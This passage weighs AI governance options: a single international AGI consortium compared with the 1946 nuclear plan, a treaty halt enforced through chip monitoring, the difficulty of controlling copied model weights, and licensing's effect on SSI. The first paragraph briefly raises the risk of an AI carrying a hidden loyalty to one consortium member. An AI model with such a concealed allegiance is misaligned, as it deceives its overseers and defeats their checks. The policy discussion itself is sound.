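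**A single project** would remove the race by leaving only one team. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams where possible, and a 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would have given one secure international laboratory the exclusive right to do the most advanced work. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology in 1946, with an international authority owning or controlling all dangerous work. The Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the system was running, and the plan failed. An AI version would raise the same question of who gives up their lead first. It would also concentrate enormous power, so its members would need a way to check that the AI had no hidden loyalty to any of them.

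**A halt by treaty** would require the most intrusive inspections. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that countries should ban research into more efficient AI methods. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also asks for a prohibition, but one that could be lifted with scientific agreement and public support. Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because an authoritarian state might build AI first. thezvi asks whether he would want a halt if every country took part, because inspections could in principle address that risk but not his belief that developers can build AI safely.

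Counting chips is feasible because very few companies can make the best ones, and large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Nuclear inspectors have a similar advantage because they can weigh uranium. A trained model is harder to control, since anyone who has the file can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. A treaty would therefore work better if countries signed it before a dangerous model existed.

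SSI would gain more than most companies from a licensing requirement that also bound its competitors, because it could then be cautious without falling behind them. It would also have to show a regulator its secret research, and it could not start its largest training runs until the regulator agreed that its safety work was ahead of its capabilities.
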